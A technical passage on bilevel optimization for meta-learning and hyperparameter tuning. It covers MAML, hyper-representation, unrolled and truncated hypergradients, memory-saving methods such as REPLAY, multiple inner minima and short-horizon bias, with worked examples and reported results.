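The meta-training error is the query loss added up over the training tasks. With $N$ tasks, $w$ consists of separate parts $w^1, \dots, w^N$, and

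$$L_\lambda(w) = \sum_{j=1}^N L^j(w^j, \lambda, S_j), \qquad E(w, \lambda) = \sum_{j=1}^N L^j(w^j, \lambda, Q_j),$$

where $S_j$ and $Q_j$ are the support and query sets of task $j$. The tasks share only $\lambda$, so for a fixed $\lambda$ the inner problem splits into $N$ independent training runs.

Hyperparameter tuning chooses $\lambda$ to get a good model $w$, whereas meta-learning trains many models $w^j$ to get a good $\lambda$ and then discards the models. Cross-validation falls between the two because it fits one model per fold of a single dataset and chooses one $\lambda$ for all of them, as if each fold were a task.

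### Replacing the minimum with T steps

Since a neural network's best weights have no formula, Franceschi and colleagues replace the inner minimum with the result of $T$ steps of an optimizer:

$$w_0 = \Phi_0(\lambda), \qquad w_t = \Phi_t(w_{t-1}, \lambda), \qquad f_T(\lambda) = E(w_T, \lambda).$$

Here $\Phi_0$ sets the starting point and $\Phi_t$ is the $t$-th update, for example $w - \alpha \nabla L_\lambda(w)$. If all these maps are smooth, the chain rule gives the gradient of $f_T$, which makes gradient descent on $\lambda$ possible. In this version of the problem, $\lambda$ can also include parts of the optimizer, such as the step sizes that Meta-SGD learns. Step sizes have no role in the exact program when the inner minimum is unique, because that minimum doesn't depend on how the optimizer reaches it.

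MAML is the case in which $\Phi_0(\lambda) = \lambda$ and $\lambda$ appears nowhere else, so it fits the exact program poorly. If each task's loss has a single minimum and the inner loop reaches it, the adapted parameters are the same for every starting point, so $f$ is constant and the hypergradient is zero. With such losses, MAML can learn only if the inner loop stops before it converges.

The signal fades quickly in the flat and steep quadratic tasks used earlier to illustrate MAML. With $\alpha = 0.2$ as before, a task with curvature $a$ has weight $a(1-\alpha a)^{2T}$ in the outer loss after $T$ steps. For the flat task, this weight falls from 0.64 after one step to about 0.012 after ten. For the steep task, it is practically zero after ten steps.

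Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, identify this fading as an obstacle when adaptation needs many steps. They add a penalty for moving away from the starting point, so the inner problem becomes

$$\min_w \; L_S(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - \theta\|^2 .$$

The minimizer now depends on $\theta$ no matter how long the optimizer runs. For a quadratic task with solution $c$, it is $(ac + \gamma\theta)/(a+\gamma)$, a weighted average of $c$ and the shared starting point $\theta$.

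Stopping early has a similar effect to this penalty. Five steps with $\alpha = 0.2$ cover 67% of the distance from $\theta$ to the solution on the flat task and almost all of it on the steep task. The penalty with $\gamma = 0.5$ covers 67% and 89%. In both cases the parameters stay closer to $\theta$ in the directions where the support loss is flatter. This is useful when the support set has five images and a full fit would mostly memorize them. MAML's small number of inner steps therefore saves computation and also regularizes the parameters toward the learned starting point.

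### Sharing layers instead of a starting point

The exact program is more informative when $\lambda$ changes the inner loss. In hyper-representation, Franceschi and colleagues' few-shot method, all the layers of a neural network except the last form a feature map $h_\lambda$ that every task shares, and their weights are the outer variable. The last layer is a linear classifier with separate weights $w^j$ for each task, which start at zero and are trained for $T$ gradient steps on the support set. The outer loop then changes the features so that the trained classifiers do better on their query sets.

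The features affect the query loss both because the query images pass through them and because the classifier was trained on them. On a new task, the features stay fixed and all the labelled examples go towards training the last layer. MAML, by contrast, updates every layer for every task.

Hyper-representation scored 50.54% on 5-way MiniImagenet with one example per class and 64.53% with five, using a residual network, a deeper design with shortcuts between layers. MAML scored 48.70% and 63.11% with a four-layer network. With the same four-layer network, hyper-representation scored 47.51% in the one-shot setting, slightly below MAML and within MAML's error margin of 1.75 points, so its higher score with the residual network reflects the bigger network. SNAIL, which uses attention and convolutions over the examples instead of inner gradient steps, scored 55.71% and 68.88% with a similar residual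 network. On Omniglot, hyper-representation scored 0.1 to 0.5 points below MAML in all four standard settings.

These results show that adapting only the last layer reduces accuracy only slightly on these benchmarks, at least when the outer loop has trained the features for that purpose. They don't justify replacing MAML.

Franceschi and colleagues also tested training without separate support and query sets. Normally, each one-shot training task had one support image and 15 query images per class. In the altered version, both loops used the same 16 images per class. One-shot accuracy on new tasks fell from 47.51% to 29.63%, where guessing gives 20%. (When both loops shared a single image per class, accuracy was barely above guessing.) A plausible reason is that the outer loop then favors features that make images easy to memorize, which the split is meant to prevent.

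The experiment changed more than the split, since the altered version practised with 16 images per class and then had to adapt to one. But ordinary joint training of features and classifiers, also on 16 unsplit images per class, reached 40.46%. Pretraining a somewhat wider network to distinguish all 64 training classes reached 43.02%. Without held-out data, then, the full bilevel method did worse than methods that have no inner loop. (The same set of experiments includes a version that ignores the inner training dynamics, which belongs with the question of whether second-order terms are needed.)

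### When more steps give the right answer

Replacing the minimum with $T$ steps raises the question of whether a large $T$ leads to the solution of the original program. Franceschi and colleagues prove that it does under these assumptions:

- The set $\Lambda$ is closed and bounded.
- The outer objective is continuous, and there is one limit, valid for every $\lambda$, on how fast it changes with $w$.
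- The inner objective is continuous and has exactly one minimizer $w_\lambda$ for every $\lambda$.
- These minimizers stay within a bounded region.
- The optimizer converges uniformly, so for any tolerance some number of steps is enough for all values of $\lambda$ at once.

As $T$ grows, the lowest value of $f_T$ then approaches the lowest value of $f$. The minimizers of $f_T$ also approach minimizers of $f$, in the sense that the limit of any convergent sequence of them minimizes $f$. The argument is short. If $C$ is the limit on how fast $E$ changes with $w$, then

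$$|f_T(\lambda) - f(\lambda)| \le C\, \|w_T - w_\lambda\| ,$$

and uniform convergence makes the right-hand side small for every $\lambda$ together. Two functions that are close everywhere have nearly the same lowest value. Franceschi, Grazzi and colleagues (2018), in *Far-HO*, a paper on software for these problems, add that with a unique inner minimizer and some regularity the gradient of $f_T$ converges to that of $f$ as well.

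Uniform convergence is easy to obtain when the inner loss is strongly convex, which means that its curvature is at least some positive number $m$ in every direction. If the curvature is also at most $M$, each step of gradient descent with a suitable step size multiplies the error by at most $(M-m)/(M+m)$, which is less than 1. The ridge regression loss is strongly convex. Franceschi and colleagues also treat the logistic regression loss in hyper-representation as strongly convex, but in general this requires a penalty on the weights. Without one, scaling up the weights of a classifier that separates its five training images always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimizer.

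The theorem concerns the global minimizers of $f_T$, which is usually not convex, so gradient descent on $\lambda$ may not find them. For MAML with unique task minima, the theorem holds but doesn't help choose a starting point, because $f$ is constant and every starting point minimizes it.

Solving the bilevel program more exactly also does not necessarily improve results on new data. Franceschi and colleagues tested this on a problem with a closed-form inner solution. They used a pretrained network to extract 256 features from each Omniglot character. The outer variable was a 256 × 256 matrix that transformed these features, and the inner problem was ridge regression on the transformed features. The data had 100 classes, each with three training, three validation and 15 test images.

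As the theorem predicts, the outer objective got closer to its exact counterpart as $T$ increased. But test accuracy was better with a smaller $T$ than the one that best approximated the inner solution. The matrix has 65,536 entries, the validation set has only 300 images, and validation accuracy was already close to 100% with $T = 4$. Optimizing the outer objective further largely overfit those images, and a short inner run limited this overfitting.

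Short runs were also much cheaper:

| Inner steps $T$ | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 60 | 119 | 356 | 1,344 | 5,532 | 320 |

Franceschi and colleagues describe the running time as linear in $T$, and the figures fit a fixed time of about 40 seconds plus about 20 seconds per inner step. Computing the exact solution took less time than running 16 steps, but it is possible only because the inner problem is a penalized least-squares fit.

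In a second experiment, more inner steps gave lower test error. It used 90 synthetic data points with 30 features, only five of them informative, and learned a separate penalty for each feature. The average test error was 43.49% with 10 inner steps, 5.22% with 50 and 0.50% with 250, compared with 0.57% for the exact solution. Ten steps left the model underfitted. A small $T$ is therefore not always better, and for few-shot learning Franceschi and colleagues choose $T$ on held-out tasks. Gradient-based tuning can still overfit to reused validation data, which *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimization models, lists among the method's limitations.

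### Several inner minima

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the inner problem has a unique minimizer. A neural network with more parameters than training examples typically has infinitely many weight settings that reach the lowest loss. Then $f_T(\lambda)$ converges, at best, to the outer loss at whichever minimizer the optimizer reaches. This can be higher than $f(\lambda)$, which uses the inner minimizer with the lowest outer loss.

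Liu, Mu and colleagues (2020), in *A Generic First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Bi-Level Programming Beyond Lower-Level Singleton*, give a small example in which the optimizer's choice ruins the answer. The outer variable is a single number, $w$ has two entries, and

$$E = \tfrac12(\lambda - w_2)^2 + \tfrac12(w_1 - 1)^2, \qquad L_\lambda = \tfrac12 w_1^2 - \lambda w_1 .$$

The inner loss is minimized when $w_1 = \lambda$, whatever the value of $w_2$, because it doesn't contain $w_2$. The best solution is $\lambda = w_1 = w_2 = 1$, where the outer loss is zero. But gradient descent on the inner loss never changes $w_2$. If $w_2$ starts at 0, the outer loss after convergence is $\tfrac12\lambda^2 + \tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2$, which is lowest at $\lambda = \tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac14$. If $w_2$ starts at $c$, the result is $\lambda = (1+c)/2$. More inner steps don't help, and the hypergradient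 is correct for the function the algorithm minimizes. The answer is wrong because it depends on the initial value of $w_2$, which has no effect on the inner loss.

They fix this by updating $w$ with a mixture of the inner and outer gradients. In the example, the outer gradient pulls $w_2$ towards $\lambda$, and the method finds the true solution. They prove convergence without assuming a unique inner minimizer, but the inner loss must be convex and the outer loss strongly convex in $w$.

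Sow, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Bilevel Optimization with Multiple Inner Minima*, replace the inner problem with a constraint:

$$\min_{\lambda, w} E(w, \lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_\lambda(w) \le \min_u L_\lambda(u).$$

The algorithm updates $\lambda$ and $w$ together, while a multiplier increases the penalty for violating the constraint. A small penalty on the inner weights and a little slack make the constraint smooth and possible to satisfy strictly. The method needs no second derivatives. Its convergence rate was the first for problems with several inner minima, although the inner loss must again be convex.

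On the example above, it reached the optimum, whereas standard unrolling and implicit differentiation got stuck. It also classified the 20 Newsgroups text collection with 79.26% accuracy, against 76.20% for both standard methods and 78.92% for a version of gradient mixing. That classifier was linear with a tunable penalty on every weight, so its training problem has a unique minimum whenever the penalties are positive. The gain may therefore come more from faster optimization than from choosing well among minima.

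A convex inner loss doesn't guarantee a well-behaved outer problem. If the inner loss is $\lambda w$ with $w$ between −1 and 1, the minimizer jumps from 1 to −1 as $\lambda$ increases through zero. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) cites a result that when the inner loss is only convex, the outer objective can be discontinuous and may have no stationary points, in which case a search for a small hypergradient has nothing to find.

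Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-differentiate*, replace convexity with the assumption that the inner minima form one smooth, connected surface and that the inner objective has positive curvature in the directions that leave it. They prove that a hypergradient then exists as long as the best point on the surface is unique, even though the surface contains infinitely many minima. When several points tie for best, the hypergradient can fail to exist. In one example, the minima form a circle and the best point switches from one side to the other as $\lambda$ changes, which leaves a kink in the outer objective at each switch.

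Their algorithm samples many near-minimal inner solutions, keeps the one with the lowest outer loss, and differentiates at that solution. A simplified version, used to choose the mix of training data for four language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, gave the best scores among the methods tested on two mathematics benchmarks. The guarantee is much weaker at that scale, because the minima of a large network can form a surface whose dimension $k$ is very large, and halving the part of the error bound that comes from sampling takes $2^k$ times as many samples.

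All three remedies use the outer data to help choose the inner solution. This is reasonable when the outer data are available and $w$ is the final product, as in data selection. It is harder to justify in few-shot learning, because a new task has no query labels to guide the choice.

### What an optimizer picks by default

Most practitioners use none of these remedies and accept the minimum that their optimizer reaches. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) studied which minimum the optimizer reaches. A cold-start method restarts the inner training from the same point after every outer update. For a quadratic inner loss, gradient descent then finds the minimum closest to that point. This qualifies the earlier argument about MAML, because when the inner loss has many minima, the starting point can still matter after the inner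 loop has fully converged.

A warm-start method continues from the previous inner solution, which takes less compute and is common in practice. If the inner loss is strongly convex and the inner optimization fully converges, warm and cold starts are equivalent. If the inner loss has many minima, their results can differ greatly. Vicol and colleagues demonstrated this with dataset distillation, in which the outer variable is a tiny artificial training set and the outer loss measures how well a model trained on it does on the original data. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

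| Accuracy on the original data | MNIST, 1 learned image | MNIST, 10 learned images | CIFAR-10, 1 learned image | CIFAR-10, 10 learned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% | 17.6% | 46.9% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% | 50.3% | 59.8% |
| New model trained on the warm-start images | 12.9% | 17.1% | 10.2% | 8.9% |

In a warm-start run that optimized a single training image, the classifier reached 90.8% accuracy on ten digits, but a new model trained on the final image did barely better than guessing. The image had kept changing during the run, and the classifier retained what it had learned from earlier versions. Most of the information about the original data had ended up in the classifier's inner weights rather than in the image, which was the outer variable the procedure was supposed to optimize.

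MAML and hyper-representation avoid this kind of memory because they discard each task's parameters after every outer step. A method that adjusts a reward while one agent keeps training is a warm-start method, so its final reward may be poor for training a new agent, even if the agent trained alongside it performs well.

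## Hypergradients by differentiating through the inner loop

When the inner loop has a fixed number of steps $T$, the outer objective $f_T(\lambda) = E(w_T, \lambda)$ is built from $T$ chained updates, so the chain rule gives its exact derivative. This method is called unrolling, or iterative differentiation (ITD). It doesn't need the inner loop to converge and, unlike implicit differentiation, it can tune step sizes. But the derivative calculation has to include every training step.

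### The multi-step formula

In the recursion $w_t = \Phi_t(w_{t-1}, \lambda)$, a small change in $\lambda$ affects $w_t$ directly, through update $t$, and indirectly, through $w_{t-1}$. Let $A_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\Phi_t$ with respect to $w_{t-1}$, and $B_t$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to $\lambda$. The total derivative $Z_t = dw_t/d\lambda$ then satisfies

$$Z_t = A_t Z_{t-1} + B_t ,$$

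and expanding this from the last step backwards gives

$$Z_T = B_T + A_T B_{T-1} + A_T A_{T-1} B_{T-2} + \dots + A_T \cdots A_2 B_1 + A_T \cdots A_1 Z_0 .$$

Each term takes the direct effect of $\lambda$ on one update and carries it through all the later updates. If the inner loop is gradient descent with step size $\alpha$, then $A_t$ is $I - \alpha \nabla^2_w L_\lambda(w_{t-1})$ and $B_t$ is $-\alpha$ times the mixed second derivative. For a starting point that does not depend on $\lambda$, the hypergradient is therefore

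$$\nabla f_T(\lambda) = \nabla_\lambda E - \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla^2_{\lambda w} L_\lambda(w_t) \left[\prod_{j=t+1}^{T-1} \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2_w L_\lambda(w_j)\big)\right] \nabla_w E(w_T, \lambda),$$

which is the form that Ji, Yang and Liang (2021) give in *Bilevel Optimization*. In MAML the inner loss does not contain $\lambda$, so every $B_t$ is zero. Only the last term of the expansion is left, with $Z_0 = I$, and the hypergradient is the query gradient multiplied by all $T$ of the factors $I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(w_j)$.

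As a one-parameter example of the sum, let the inner loss be $\tfrac12(w-\lambda)^2$ and the outer loss $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$, with $w_0 = 0$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $T = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$. Each update moves $w$ halfway to $\lambda$, so $w$ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The slope of the outer loss at the final $w$ is $0.875 - 2 = -1.125$. Both $A_t$ and $B_t$ equal 0.5 at every step.

| Update | Direct effect of λ | Factor from later updates | Contribution to the hypergradient |
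|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5625 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2813 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.1406 |
| Total | | | −0.984 |

If the inner loop ran to convergence, $w$ would equal $\lambda$ and the hypergradient would be $\lambda - 2 = -1$. Three steps give a value close to this, partly because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The outer slope is 12.5% too large, and $dw_3/d\lambda = 0.875$ is 12.5% too small.

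### Reverse mode and forward mode

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe two ways to compute the sum. Reverse mode first runs the whole inner loop and then works backwards from the outer loss, as backpropagation does through the layers of a network:

```
for t = 1 to T:
    w[t] = Φ_t(w[t-1], λ)         # store every w[t]
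p = gradient of E in w, at w[T]   # a row vector
g = gradient of E in λ, at w[T]
for t = T down to 1:
    g = g + p·B_t
    p = p·A_t
return g + p·Z_0                  # Z_0 = 0 unless the start depends on λ
```

The backward loop has to include $t = 1$. The published pseudocode stops one step early, which contradicts the paper's formula and would give −0.844 in the example above.

Forward mode updates $Z$ alongside the training run:

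```
Z = Z_0
for t = 1 to T:
    Z = A_t·Z + B_t               # derivatives taken at the current w
    w = Φ_t(w, λ)                 # overwrite the old w
return (gradient of E in λ) + (gradient of E in w)·Z
```

Both algorithms only multiply $A_t$ by vectors, so they don't need to write out the matrix, which for a large network would be as unmanageable as the Hessian it contains. Each multiplication requires only a Hessian-vector product, which can be computed by taking the dot product of the gradient $\nabla L(w)$ with the vector and differentiating the result with respect to $w$. This takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient.

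Reverse mode carries a single vector from step to step, so its running time hardly depends on the number of outer variables, but it needs the stored path. Forward mode does not store the path, but it carries a matrix $Z$ with one column per outer variable, and each column takes about as much computation as another training run. Forward mode is the better choice for a learning rate and a momentum setting because it takes about as long as reverse mode and its memory use does not grow with $T$. It is impractical for MAML, because $Z$ would have as many columns as the network has parameters.

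Forward mode also makes a hypergradient available at every step, since $Z_t$ is always up to date. Franceschi and colleagues use this to adjust hyperparameters during a training run, which would suit an endless stream of data.

With minibatch SGD, $\Phi_t$ contains the batch drawn at step $t$, so the hypergradient is exact only for the path that the sampled batches produce. A backward pass that recomputes any of the steps has to reuse the same batches and repeat any other randomness. The hypergradient changes with the draw, and an outer loop that always used the same draw could overfit $\lambda$ to it. For this reason, *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) used a new random seed for each hypergradient when learning step-size schedules. If the optimizer keeps a velocity or other running averages, the state in the recursion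 includes them as well as $w$.

### Recovering the path without storing it

Reverse mode's memory use was the main obstacle for years. If a network has one gigabyte of parameters and trains for tens of thousands of steps, storing the parameters at every step takes tens of terabytes.

Maclaurin and colleagues avoid storing the training path by running training backwards. SGD with momentum keeps a velocity. At each step it shrinks the velocity by a factor such as 0.9, adds a multiple of the negative gradient, and moves the parameters along the result. With exact arithmetic, each step can be reversed by subtracting the move, recomputing the gradient at the recovered parameters, and solving for the old velocity. On a real computer this "fails utterly", in the paper's words. Multiplying by 0.9 destroys some of the velocity's last digits, and the backward run repeatedly divides by 0.9, so the errors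 grow exponentially. Some loss of information is unavoidable, because good training takes many starting points to the same optimum and the starting point can't be recovered from the optimum alone.

They solve this by saving only the lost digits. At a momentum factor of 0.9, these take about 0.15 bits per parameter per step, compared with 32 bits for the parameter, a 200-fold reduction. With this method they tuned 800 separate learning rates for a 100-step training run and created a ten-image training set starting from blank images. The algorithm also returned the gradient for the initial weights, which MAML would optimize in its outer loop two years later. They decided not to optimize these weights, citing "philosophical vertigo", because learning the starting point blurs the line between learning and meta-learning.

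Reversal has not become the standard method. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, point out that even SGD without momentum isn't reversible and that precision remains a problem in practice. Checkpointing, which is more general, saves the state every $\sqrt T$ steps and recomputes each segment from its checkpoint when the backward pass reaches it. Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm applies this recursively. It splits the run into $k$ segments and saves only their starting states, then splits the last segment the same way, and so on until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory to differentiate. It then deletes those states and moves to the preceding segment.

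The table gives the extra time and memory each method needs, following *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), with REPLAY added. One update takes time $c$, the inner variable has $d$ entries and the outer variable has $p$. The table omits constant factors, but checkpointing roughly doubles the time of reverse mode.

| Method | Time | Memory | Exact for $f_T$? |
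|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mode | $cpT$ | $dp$ | yes |
| Reverse mode | $cT$ | $dT$ | yes |
| Reverse mode with checkpoints | $2cT$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ | yes |
| REPLAY | $cT(1 + \log_k T)$ | $dk\log_k T$ | yes |
| Truncation to the last $K$ steps | $cK$ | $dK$ | no |

For 10,000 training steps and $k = 10$, REPLAY holds about 40 states and does the work of about five training runs.

### Differentiating only the last steps

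Truncation runs the inner loop for all $T$ steps but stops the backward pass after $K$ steps. In the one-parameter example, keeping only the last step gives a hypergradient of −0.5625, and keeping the last two gives −0.844. Each further step back contributes half as much as the one before, because each update multiplies the effects of earlier updates by 0.5.

Shaban and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when the inner loss is strongly convex. If its curvature is at least $m$ in every direction and $\alpha$ is small enough, the error of the truncated hypergradient is at most

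$$\frac{(1-\alpha m)^K}{\alpha m}\, \|\nabla_w E\| \, \max_t \|B_t\| .$$

Under further conditions, even $K = 1$ leads the outer loop to an exact stationary point. One condition is that the direct dependence of $E$ on $\lambda$ must not interfere with its dependence through $w$. If we add $\tfrac12\lambda^2$ to the outer loss of the example and let the inner loop converge, the true optimum is $\lambda = 1$. Truncation to one step halves the effect through $w$ but leaves the direct effect unchanged, so the outer loop settles at $\lambda = 2/3$. *PARL* has such a direct term because it scores comparisons with the same reward that trained the policy.

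For plain MAML, truncation removes everything. The starting point enters only at the first step, so a backward pass that stops earlier never reaches it and returns zero. (The first-order approximation is a different shortcut, which goes all the way back to the start but ignores curvature along the way.)

Short backward passes did well in the experiments. One task was to clean a set of 5,000 handwritten digits, half of them mislabelled, by learning a weight for each image. The inner loop trained a linear classifier for 100 steps. Test accuracy was 87.50% with $K = 1$, 88.05% with $K = 5$ and 88.33% with the full backward pass, and $K = 5$ took about half as long as the full pass. The true hypergradient did not go to zero with truncation, although the problem met almost all the conditions of the theorem.

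Shaban and colleagues also tried one-shot classification on Omniglot. A penalty pulled each task's weights towards a centre that was one of the outer variables, so $\lambda$ affected every inner step and truncated backpropagation still gave a usable hypergradient. The total times below are the number of outer steps multiplied by the reported time per step.

| Inner steps | Steps differentiated | Outer steps | Accuracy | Total time |
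|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5,000 | 95.6% | 2,000 s |
| 50 | 10 | 5,000 | 96.3% | 3,500 s |
| 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 95.8% | 11,000 s |
| 50 | 1 | 15,000 | 97.7% | 6,000 s |
| 50 | 10 | 15,000 | 97.8% | 10,500 s |
| 1 | 1 | 15,000 | 96.6% | 1,500 s |

Using the saved time for more outer steps clearly helped. The single-step inner loop in the last row did worse than the truncated 50-step loops at the same number of outer steps, but it took at most a quarter of the time, so the comparison is not quite fair. The truncation error shrank exponentially with $K$ only when the penalty was on, which suggests the convexity assumption matters in practice.

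Dropping early steps can even make the hypergradient more accurate as an estimate of the exact bilevel one. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) analysed quadratic problems in which the error of the unrolled derivative grows at first, while $w$ itself steadily approaches the solution. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extend the analysis beyond quadratics. Suppose each update shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor $\rho$. Then the error of the derivative after $t$ steps is at most

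$$\rho^t \,\|Z_0 - Z_\star\| + t\rho^{\,t-1}\, \Gamma\, \|w_0 - w_\star\| ,$$

where the star marks exact values and $\Gamma$ depends on how fast $A_t$ and $B_t$ change with $w$. The second term rises before it falls. It peaks after about 10 steps when $\rho = 0.9$ and after about 100 when $\rho = 0.99$. The cause is that the early $A_t$ and $B_t$ come from points far from the solution.

The ridge regression with one coefficient shows the effect. At $\lambda = 1$ the solution is 1.6 and its exact derivative is −0.32. Gradient descent starts from $w = 10$ with a step size of 0.01, so $\rho = 0.9$. After ten steps $w$ has covered 65% of the distance to the solution, but the unrolled derivative is −0.86, which is further from −0.32 than its initial value of zero. After 50 steps it is −0.366. Backpropagating through only the last 25 of those 50 steps gives −0.321 and uses half the memory. Mehmood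 and colleagues show that a warm start has a similar benefit, because the inner loop then begins near the solution, after the misleading early steps. A smaller step size also weakens the effect, but it slows convergence.

### Unrolling large models

Differentiating exactly through thousands of training steps is now possible for models with billions of parameters. Engstrom and colleagues use REPLAY to choose training data, with the number of copies of each example as the outer variable. They cannot differentiate with respect to a whole number, so they give every example a small extra weight at one training step and compute the hypergradient for those weights. They add a copy of an example if its entry is negative, meaning that more of it would lower the target loss, and remove one if the entry is positive. In each round, they change a random subset of the counts and then retrain the model.

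On the small track of DataComp, a contest in selecting image–caption pairs for training a vision model, this approach improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on random selection. They also selected data for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

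| Data for Gemma-2B | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS, an earlier method | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected with hypergradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

These gains are modest, and the run showed signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising with 270,679 counts tuned on a handful of target examples. Hypergradients had a larger effect when used to attack a classifier by altering a small fraction of its training images. The attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

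Checkpointing and REPLAY reduce the number of stored states, but even one differentiated inner step can fill a chip's memory. Standard software applies backpropagation to a program that already contains backpropagation, and has to keep the intermediate values of both. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) rearrange this calculation in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. A Hessian is symmetric, so multiplying it by a vector from the left or from the right gives the same numbers. The right-hand product can be computed by applying forward-mode differentiation to the inner backward pass, which avoids storing that pass's intermediate values. The change takes a few lines of code and leaves the hypergradient exact, but Kemaev and colleagues found it in none of the open-source packages they checked.

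The experiments used language models of 57 to 306 million parameters and three outer problems: learning rates, MAML's starting point, and weights on the training data. In 80% of the configurations, memory for intermediate values fell by about 75%, and the best savings exceeded 90%. Time per outer step fell by a median of 12% and at most 25%. The memory savings grow with the number of layers. In models of up to 16 billion parameters, they levelled off at about 10-fold on GPUs and 23- to 25-fold on Google's TPU chips. At one billion parameters and above, however, the standard program would not have fitted on any available device.

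These figures leave out the stored parameters and optimizer states, which still grow with $T$. The main tests used inner loops of only two, four or eight steps and measured memory and speed, but not the quality of the learned outer variables. Short loops also remain common in applications. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) meta-learns LoRA weights and their step sizes so that a single gradient step on a passage of text helps a language model answer questions about it.

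### Exact gradients that are no help

An unrolled hypergradient can be correct but useless because it is vanishingly small or extremely large. As in one-step MAML, each inner step multiplies earlier effects by $1 - \alpha h$ in a direction of curvature $h$. With $\alpha h = 0.1$, a hundred steps shrink an effect to 0.003% of its size. Neural networks also have directions of negative curvature, and with $\alpha h = -0.1$, a hundred steps magnify an effect almost 14,000 times. Vanishing factors are harmless if $\lambda$ acts at every step, since the recent terms survive, but in MAML the outer variable is the initialization, so the whole hypergradient vanishes. Exploding factors are harmful in both cases.

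When this kind of growth dominates, training becomes chaotic, and tiny changes in $\lambda$ lead to quite different final weights. Maclaurin and colleagues saw this in a small network trained for only 50 steps. At high learning rates, the final loss was so jagged as a function of the learning rate that its slope did not indicate the overall trend. They worked around the problem by starting with small learning rates and stopping the outer loop when the hypergradients began to grow.

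In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) studied a learned optimizer, a small network that computes the weight updates for another network. They unrolled its training of a digit classifier on one fixed batch, so nothing was random. The outer loss was smooth for short unrolls and partly jagged for longer ones. They chose this example from ten candidates to show the problem, and many other directions were flat and well behaved.

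Averaging the outer loss over small random changes to $\lambda$ made it smooth again. But averaging the exact hypergradients gives a poor estimate of the smoothed loss's slope, because a few of them are enormous. As an alternative, Metz and colleagues point to black-box estimates, which perturb $\lambda$, run the inner loop and compare the resulting losses, without differentiating anything. Their variance stays bounded if the loss is bounded, but they work badly when $\lambda$ has many entries, the case hypergradients were meant to handle.

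Another option is to change the inner training so that the trained weights respond more smoothly to the outer variable. Engstrom and colleagues found that hypergradients of standard training routines were often infinite. To measure smoothness, they train three times, moving $\lambda$ by the same small amount between runs, and check whether each weight moves in the same direction both times. For an image classifier, widening the network, scaling down the final output and placing batch normalization before each nonlinearity all made the response smoother, but slightly reduced accuracy. Smoother routines also let hypergradients change the validation loss more. This looks like the most practical remedy so far for long runs, though it requires the freedom to redesign the inner loop.

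### Loops that are too short

The easiest way to avoid exploding products is to unroll fewer steps. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), most methods unroll only tens of steps, while solving the same inner problems from scratch may take 100,000 to over a million. The hypergradient is then well behaved, but it is the gradient of the outer loss after those few steps, not at the solution of the inner problem.

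*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) shows how badly this can turn out when the outer loop tunes a learning rate. Suppose a loss has one steep direction with curvature 1 and one flat direction with curvature 0.01. The parameters start at the minimum in the steep direction and 10 units away from it in the flat one. At every step, noise shifts the apparent minimum in each direction by a random amount with variance 1. The expected loss starts 0.50 above its minimum.

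| Step size | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | just under 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

Optimizing the step size for the loss after one step gives a value of about 0.01, because a larger one lets noise push the steep parameter off its minimum. Over 500 steps, the larger step size reaches a much lower loss because it makes substantial progress in the flat direction, and reducing it near the end would remove most of the remaining noise.

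In a 1,000-dimensional version, Wu and colleagues compared schedules for the learning rate and momentum over 250 steps. The schedule optimized for the whole run reached a loss of 4.25. The one optimized one step at a time reached 63.86, which was worse than the 42.19 reached with the best fixed settings. The bias arises only with both noise and unequal curvature; if either is missing, optimizing one step at a time is optimal.

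The effect on a real network was larger. They tuned learning-rate schedules for a digit classifier with horizons between 100 and 20,000 steps, then trained for 20,000 steps with each schedule. The schedule tuned for 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the one tuned for 20,000, though the gap in classification error was smaller. Removing the noise by using a single batch for the whole look-ahead instead made the learning rates so large that training became unstable. They suggest using larger batches or optimizers that even out the curvature, but did not test whether these are enough.

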